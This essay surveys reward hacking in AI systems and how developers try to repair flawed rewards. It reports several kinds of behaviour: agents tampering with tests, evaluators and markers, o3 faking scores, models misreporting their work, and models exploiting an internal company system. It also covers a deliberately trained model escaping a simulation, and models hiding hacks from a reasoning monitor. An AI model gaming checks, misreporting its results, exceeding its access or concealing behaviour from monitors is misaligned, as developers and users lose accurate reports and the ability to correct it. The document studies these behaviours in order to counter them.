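In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Import AI (2025) recounts that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the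 evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Kernel evaluators are prone to this kind of fault. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel tasks, lists several common hacks. In one, the kernel does nothing, which makes it very fast, and it passes because the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds a correct answer from earlier.

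Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, evolves programs in a similar way and scores them with an evaluator that the user writes. It works best where software can check an answer thoroughly, as in some mathematical problems. If the evaluator has a gap, the search can find programs that score well by exploiting it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The language model inside it stays fixed while the surrounding software evolves, including its editing tools and the way it chooses between attempts. The system keeps an archive of agents, and those with high scores on programming tasks are more likely to become parents. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Much of this gain was real improvement, since the best agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks on a second benchmark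 not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem, which was that the language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, and made up the results. To detect this, they had the software put markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for a record with no sign of imitation and another for using tools in every call to the model.

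One agent scored 1.67 by partly reducing the problem. Another reached the perfect score after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. This tampering resembles GenProg's deletion of the answer files. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such hacking was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding an evaluator therefore seems to help, but an agent that controls the evidence can still disable an evaluator whose code it has never read.

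*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often reward hacking occurs, which the anecdotes cannot show. It covers agents that repeatedly revise code, which is not always evolution in the strict sense. The agents could see one set of evaluations, and the researchers withheld another to represent the real task. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems, the visible score rose without any gain on the real task. The rate of hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures use a broad definition of hacking, which includes code that fits the visible tests too closely without exploiting any fault in them.

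Selecting on hidden scores may reduce the problem. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent that improves code for AI research. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a task. The system then keeps or rejects each new version of the agent based on a private score, measured on other data. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

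The researchers then tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in selection. They compared each kernel's speed by itself, which the agent could see, with its effect when used in training a real neural network. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, or from about 21 to 12 of the 38 cases. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed by hand over two years. The sample is small and comes from one run, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is that whenever the evolved agent asks for code, it adds a reminder that private data will decide the score.

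Another rewrite changed the evaluation itself. One task's scoring script crashed on all of its test cases if any one of them failed, and the evolved agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the fault was presumably costing the agent points, so an honest repair would also raise its score. The agent could make the repair only because it could change how the scoring script behaved, and the same access would have let it tamper with the score.

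## How AI systems game the rewards they are trained on

Early AI systems gamed their rewards much as evolving programs do, by chancing on behavior that scored well. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a program that steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought the claw had grabbed it. In 2024, Denison and others reported that language models could move from flattery to editing their own reward.

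Most of the figures published since then come from evaluations, which are tests that people run on a model after training. Evaluation scores don't change the model's weights, so they aren't training signals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point about its own work, and treats cheating in evaluations as evidence that cheating earned rewards during training, since the training tasks are presumably similar. This inference is reasonable, but hacking that developers catch during training is better evidence, and developers publish much less of it.

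### Rates in tests of finished models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model before its release. METR counted a run as a hack if o3 tried to exploit a fault in the scoring code or get around the task, whether or not the attempt worked. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried to hack in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, but those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

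Even a hacking rate of 0.7% could matter in training. If a model makes eight attempts at each task, as in the example of the deleted test, about 5.5% of the groups of eight will contain at least one hack. At a hacking rate of 30%, about 94% would. If a group contains one hack that scores 1 and seven honest attempts that score 0, the update strengthens the hack by 0.875 and weakens each honest attempt by 0.125. This assumes that the hacks work and that the model hacks as often in training as in METR's tests.

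METR may also have missed some hacks. On RE-Bench its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST they had a second model flag suspect runs. When they compared the two methods on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inspecting high scores found three hacks and using a second model found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, one more than the five METR found. Both methods would miss a hack that gets an ordinary score and looks innocent to the second model.

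Instructions made little difference on the one task where METR varied them. METR ran o3 20 times with each version of the prompt and counted how often the first response contained a plan to hack. According to the table Rogero reprints, the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when it told o3 not to reward hack. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

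In another experiment, METR showed o3 one of o3's own hacking plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably judged its hacks acceptable. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks and rewarded high scores, but knows of only one person who hacked in this way. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

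In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided having to decide what counts as a hack by changing the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so they could pass only by cheating.

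The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and allowed up to ten submissions per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated at very different rates depending on the task and the wording of the prompt.

| Tasks | Altered tests | Prompt | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems | One-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short programming problems | Conflicting | Strict | 1% |
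| Short programming problems | Conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| Repairs to large programs | One-off | Strict | 76% |
| Repairs to large programs | Conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| Repairs to large programs | Conflicting | Loose | 66% |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. It worked less well on o3, which still cheated on 33% of the short problems with conflicting tests. On the large programs with conflicting tests, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%, perhaps because models turned to cheating after honest attempts had failed.

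No single percentage can therefore describe how often GPT-5 hacks. The design gives a clear count of hacks, but it measures what a model does when it cannot pass honestly, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. The rates can't be compared directly with METR's 0.7%, which comes from tasks that o3 could in principle have solved.

Later models still cheat on tasks like these. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20% when the model was prompted not to hack. Both rates were lower than those of any previous model in the comparison.

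Rogero collects several other results from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its main software tasks. Because of this, METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability. These figures are again for particular tasks, and some come from unfinished tests.

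The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model AISI examined did so at least some of the time. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI used another model to find the cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

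It's not clear whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally hacked more on the large programs, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train each model. Rogero reports that more capable models hacked less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

### Loophole use, tampering and misreporting

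Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four methods. Two use loopholes. In one, the program recognizes the particular test and returns the answer that passes. In the other, the program counts how often the test has called it, so that it can give different answers to the same input. The other two methods are forms of tampering, in which the model either edits the tests or returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

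The mix of cheating methods varied more between developers than the total cheating rates did. On large programs with conflicting tests, more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests, which the prompt prohibited. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats. These shares are approximate because another model, Claude Opus 4, classified the cheats. The mix matters in practice because locking the test files will stop the edits but not the other methods.

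Most of the examples METR describes in detail are tampering. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success. GenProg's random changes also produced a program that tampered by deleting the answer files, but only after several generations of selection. A language model can read the scoring code and tamper with the scoring in one attempt.

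Loopholes can be harder to classify. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real software. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The repairs were real and the tests ran as written. Such a repair might satisfy a customer but not a researcher trying to measure programming skill.

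Misreporting is hard to count because somebody has to compare what the model wrote with what it did, and the mismatch is easy to miss. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the flagged runs, Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. peralice missed this at first and suspected that the graders were wrong.

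*Reward Hacking* lists simpler cases for Mythos Preview, such as inventing input data and citing sources it had not consulted. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not reliably mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules, but a false account can mislead an evaluator even then.

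Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organization, of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the conversations as severe. The study is a useful check on the evaluations because these users were not testing the agents, though nobody was computing a reward in their conversations either.

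### Hacking that developers found during training

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit from tasks whose instructions did mention one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

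The second habit clearly exploits a loophole. Admitting uncertainty is usually honest, so a reward that favors caveats will often favor honest answers. But a model can also earn that reward by adding caveats to every answer, whether or not it is uncertain.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. This figure isn't comparable with the rates from evaluations, because it counts tasks rather than attempts and includes faults that no model had exploited. But it shows that a large developer was training on many flawed rewards. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

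OpenAI has found tampering in training too. Rogero quotes reasoning from its models, one of which planned to make a verification step accept everything. Rogero also recounts a more serious case, in which OpenAI models exploited an internal company system for over two months and eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in July 2026. Rogero says the company kept training the models throughout, which reinforced the behavior.

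These cases don't show how often models hack their rewards, because developers choose what to publish and can report only the hacks they notice. But researchers hadn't built any of the tasks to tempt a model into hacking, so the cases show that hacking occurs even when developers are trying to prevent it.

### Experiments that invited hacking

To study how reward hacking affects a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 real training tasks whose rewards could be hacked. Models had hacked each task in earlier runs, or reviewers had found it hackable. Anthropic then put the trained model into scenarios in which another language model simulated the computer systems. Some of these scenarios were based on recent security incidents.

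In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It had never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack before this training. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity scenarios.

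The comparison with the earlier version is the best feature of the design because it separates the effect of the additional training from what the model had already learned. It shows that training on hackable rewards can be enough to produce this behavior in a simulation. A normal training run mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones, though, and the experiment does not show how much hacking such a run would need to contain to produce the same behavior. Anthropic suspects that its investment in checking tasks prevented worse incidents, which is plausible, though Anthropic is judging its own work.

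Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025. As Rogero summarizes it, models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether a model follows its grader or its users when the two disagree. They trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading software each preferred, then gave it tasks on which these preferences conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training went on. Because the researchers created the conflicts on purpose, the result is evidence of what o3 had learned to aim for, but not of how often such conflicts arise in practice.

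### Why some training signals leave more room

A model learning to predict text cannot change the text it is scored on. When a model is trained on rewards instead, the signal is R(e(a)), where a is what the model does and e(a) is the evidence the evaluator sees. The model's actions change this evidence, and some make it look better without improving anything else.

Fixed answers prevent tampering and misreporting, but a model may still learn something its developers did not want. Rogero gives the example of models trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays with known diagnoses. The models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. They did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. No model had altered a diagnosis, and the training scores were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of medical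 skill.

When software tests grade a model's work, the model's permissions determine how it can cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Much of the hacking on those tasks therefore depended on the model being able to read or change the tests.

A model in training usually cannot alter its reward model (a second model that stands in for human judges), but it can find answers that the reward model scores too highly. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. According to Rogero, the company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on some of the resulting answers, which spread the habit. This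 habit was harmless, but a harmful one could have spread in the same way.

User ratings have a similar weakness, because people can like an answer that is bad for them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

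One change in the update was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight λ and the main reward has weight 1 − λ, the totals are

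candid: 0.7 − 0.1λ, and flattering: 0.5 + 0.4λ.

The candid answer scores higher when λ is below 0.4. At λ = 0.3 it scores 0.67 and the other answer 0.62, but at λ = 0.5 it scores 0.65 and the other answer 0.70. The update then pushes the model toward the other answer, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its usual tests did not catch the problem. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, so the trial was likely to have the same error. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other results were good.

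The case shows that user ratings can contribute to a result the developer did not want, but not how much they contributed. OpenAI had made several changes at once and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

### Models that recognize tests

Many of these rates are reliable only if evaluators can see what a model is doing and the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Both conditions are becoming harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Newer models also tend to recognize tests more often.

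Noticing a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure how often it changed the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of these conversations, a judge linked signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Suspecting a test might have made the model behave better, behave worse, or make some trivial choice differently.

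peralice measured both for one task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task that does not resemble ordinary use.

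The fall resembles what happened in Avida, where Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they received his test's inputs. In both cases, behavior during the test was a poor guide to behavior outside it. But Ofria knew his test had favored the organisms that slowed down, while nobody has shown that training favored test recognition in Fable 5.2 in the same way. The model could also have learned from ordinary text that behavioral benchmarks test for cheating.

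However, METR suggests that models may treat some evaluations as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, in which case they might cheat more in tests than in real work. The published rates may therefore be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

### Whether training is more gameable than selection

None of these percentages can be compared with a figure for natural selection, because a rate of reward hacking is measured against an intended goal, and selection has none. For example, cuckoos and mice have no equivalent of GPT-5's 76% on impossible repairs.

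Taken alone, the evidence from AI systems therefore supports only the claim that training rewards can be gamed. Models have raised their test results, user ratings and scores from learned reward models without doing what developers wanted, including in ordinary training. The claim that these rewards are more gameable than evolution's target also requires the argument that a count of surviving offspring cannot be false. With that argument, the comparison holds for tampering and misreporting, but only where the model can influence the evidence behind its reward. It does not hold for prediction error on fixed text, and it is meaningless for the use of loopholes.

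## How well developers can repair a measured objective

Optimists can accept that models game their rewards but argue that developers can fix those rewards. An explicit objective is a piece of software or a set of instructions for graders. Developers can read it, log every score it produces, compare those scores with a second measure and change it. They can also retrain from a copy of the model saved before the trouble began. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing the release. Nobody can edit natural selection this way, and the defences it produces can improve slowly. The rate at which magpies in southern Spain threw out cuckoo eggs rose by only half a percentage point a year.

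Selection does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. A bird that raises a cuckoo leaves fewer young even if no creature recognizes the error, whereas a hack keeps earning reward until a developer notices it. Developers may need only days to change an objective, but they can take much longer to discover that it needs changing. OpenAI's models, for example, exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash exposed them.

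### Closing loopholes and hiding tests

The simplest repair is to remove the fault that a hack exploits. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this under controlled conditions in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions hinted at two hacks, ending the program before the tests could run and returning whatever answers the tests expected. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked in nearly every attempt by the end. They also patched the faults and trained the model on the repaired problems, and the resulting models did not hack.

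The patch worked because the researchers knew which faults to look for. Developers with thousands of training tasks don't know this. Anthropic's review of its own tasks in April 2026 took about a month.

Hidden tests can catch hacks that nobody has listed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one visible test for each programming problem and hid two others. It counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. This method catches a program that only returns the visible test's expected answer, but it can miss subtler faults. If a program is right for 90% of inputs and each hidden test uses a random input, the program will pass two hidden tests 81% of the time, ten tests 35% of the time and fifty tests 0.5% of the time. More hidden tests therefore help a good deal, provided the test writers have thought of the inputs that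 matter.

A model can adapt to a test it never sees if the hidden results determine its reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior passes. Ofria's digital organisms similarly evolved to fool a test whose workings they could not inspect. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench, but the agent that Srikanth and colleagues selected using private scores still hacked about a third of its kernel tasks.

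### Combining evaluators

Developers can also add a different kind of evaluator, such as a reviewer who reads the code after the tests have run. The way they combine the two scores can change which answer scores higher. In the earlier invented example, giving the main reward and the user ratings equal weight favored the flattering answer over the candid one. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the candid answer gets 0.6 and the flattering one gets 0.5, however highly users rate it.

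Even this rule fails if both evaluators make the same mistake. If each misses 10% of hacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same 10%, the second evaluator adds nothing. Another AI model is a cheap second evaluator, but it may be a poor choice because it may share the first one's mistakes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

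### Whether better grading closes the gap

Tests of code leave out much of what programmers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on code changes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for real software projects. All of the changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected about half. If that proportion held for a model that passes 60% of the tasks, only about 30% of its attempts would be good enough to use.

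The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to assess whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning add it to the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). An early version combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it is tidy and follows the project's conventions. Epoch AI says it does not have enough information to judge the benchmark's quality. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

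That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the other half of Fable's attempts weren't necessarily hacks, since an honest first draft can fail for many reasons. METR points out that, unlike human programmers, the agents in its study had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments.

Epoch AI provided a clearer example in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In Hong's November test of newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Neither met the employee standard on any task.

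GPT-6 Astra's developers may have trained it to do well on benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues list training to the test among the reasons why benchmark scores can mislead. They also give two innocent reasons: benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and their makers often design them to compare new models with old ones, not with people. The failures in their paper look more like bad judgment than gaming. In one experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as a major finding about what the models could do, a mistake that could only have lowered its grade.

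The ranking also depends on whose work the test samples. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Epoch's 17 points are good evidence that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in usefulness to one employer, but they don't measure how much either model games its rewards.

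Better grading narrows the gap between the score and the intended goal because it measures more of what people want, but it can take a lot of time. If a training run makes a million attempts and a maintainer needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Developers could train a model to imitate the maintainers, but they would then be using a learned reward again, and it would misjudge some attempts.

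### Detecting hacks and withholding the reward

Developers can build a detector that gives hacks a reward of zero instead of improving the whole evaluator. In the earlier model of program repair, honest work passed the tests 30% of the time and a hack passed 95% of the time. If a detector catches half of the hacks, a hack still earns 0.475 on average, so it keeps spreading, but more slowly. The detector has to catch more than 68% of hacks (1 − 0.30/0.95) for honest work to earn more.

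A good average isn't enough if some hacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 1% of attempts are hacks at first, and that 95% of those are obvious and 5% subtle. The detector catches 95% of obvious hacks and 10% of subtle ones, and never flags honest work. It starts by catching 91% of all hacks, well above the 68% it seemed to need. The same update rule as before then gives these results:

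| Round | Attempts that are hacks | Attempts the detector flags | Hacks the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 0.91% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.16% | 54% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.12% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 0.87% | 10% |
| 8 | 69% | 6.9% | 10% |

The repair works for one round. By the third round, the detector flags far fewer attempts even though hacks are slightly more common than at the start. By the fifth, it flags about as many attempts as it did at the start, but hacks are almost nine times as common. The detector hasn't changed, but training has removed the hacks it was good at catching.

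*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case from a real training run at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on a problem. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

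If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the final 126, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning to count hacks would have seen a modest fall while the total rose.

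The run was small and played no part in any production model, and the features are only an indirect sign of hacking. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the model to stop discussing hacks in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

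Developers can still read the reasoning and use it to find faulty tasks. This seems a much safer use of a detector than subtracting points for each hack it flags. Once a developer repairs a task, the old hack stops earning reward whether or not the model mentions it. But if developers keep changing the training until the detector finds nothing, they also select for hacks it misses, though more slowly than penalties would.

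### Changing what a hack teaches

Some hacks will get past any detector, so researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to limit the damage. Anthropic had found that models that learned to hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage research. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the same evaluator but ask the model for the hack during training, for example by telling it to write code that works only on the test provided. After training, they use normal instructions. The model is meant to learn to hack on request, which should make it less likely to hack, or to misbehave more generally, when nobody asks it to.

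Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, only on programs that returned the expected answer without solving the problem. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

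The method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Developers can also only ask for hacks they already know about, and the protection may fade as training continues. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

Those experiments used written examples. Jose and Stastny tested the method with rewards, using their problems that had wrong tests. One version of their instructions told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking was acceptable in this case. They scored wider misconduct by averaging ten results, eight from an automated audit and two from staged scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The inoculated models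 still hacked, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before the training that taught it to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended this view in debate, so a developer who had only asked about its views would have thought the repair had worked. But when the model later learned to hack, its misconduct was worse than without the documents. Four runs with the documents had misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

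The evidence for ordinary inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and others, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The copies later misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one.

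Inoculation may therefore leave the misconduct in place and make it depend on a trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests extra training that teaches the model to answer normally even when the inoculating phrase appears again. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reports two deliberately small experiments, proposes labeling training examples by the kind of evaluation that produced their scores, so that a model can learn how good behavior differs under weak and strong oversight.

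### Hacking rates in successive models

If these repairs work in practice, newer models should hack less. To find out, we need results from the same test. METR's much higher rate for Claude Opus 4.6 than for o3 comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show that hacking increased. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview allows a fairer comparison, because it gives rates for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on two sets of impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking* lists them:

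| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every row, and the instruction not to hack had a larger effect on it. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the interface tasks when given the same instruction. The programming figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 attempts. If so, the difference in the top row is 18 hacks against 15, which could easily be chance.

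Only a hack can pass an impossible task, so an evaluator can measure hacking by counting passes, without relying on a detector that misses subtle hacks. The rates can still mislead if models cheat less when a task looks like a test. On peralice's forbidden-shortcut task, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1, and far less often still when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

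Anthropic also changed much else between these models, so the lower rates can't be credited to any particular repair. They are still the best evidence that developers can reduce known kinds of hacking from one model to the next, which is far faster than selection improved the magpies' defenses. To reduce unknown kinds, developers need better evidence about results than the evaluator they are trying to repair provides.

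## Training AI on outcomes that really happen

In real-outcome training, developers update a model on what later happened, such as whether a forecast came true, instead of on an evaluator's judgment of its output. Real outcomes can be better evidence, and the hope is that using them could make training hard to fake for the same reason natural selection is.

### A slow test around fast learning

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels of learning. The outer level learns slowly from a test, such as death or bankruptcy, that Branwen calls "uncheatable". The inner level learns much faster, but from signals that may be misleading. For example, a company can manage its staff by counting daily users, but it will eventually fail if those users never bring in money.

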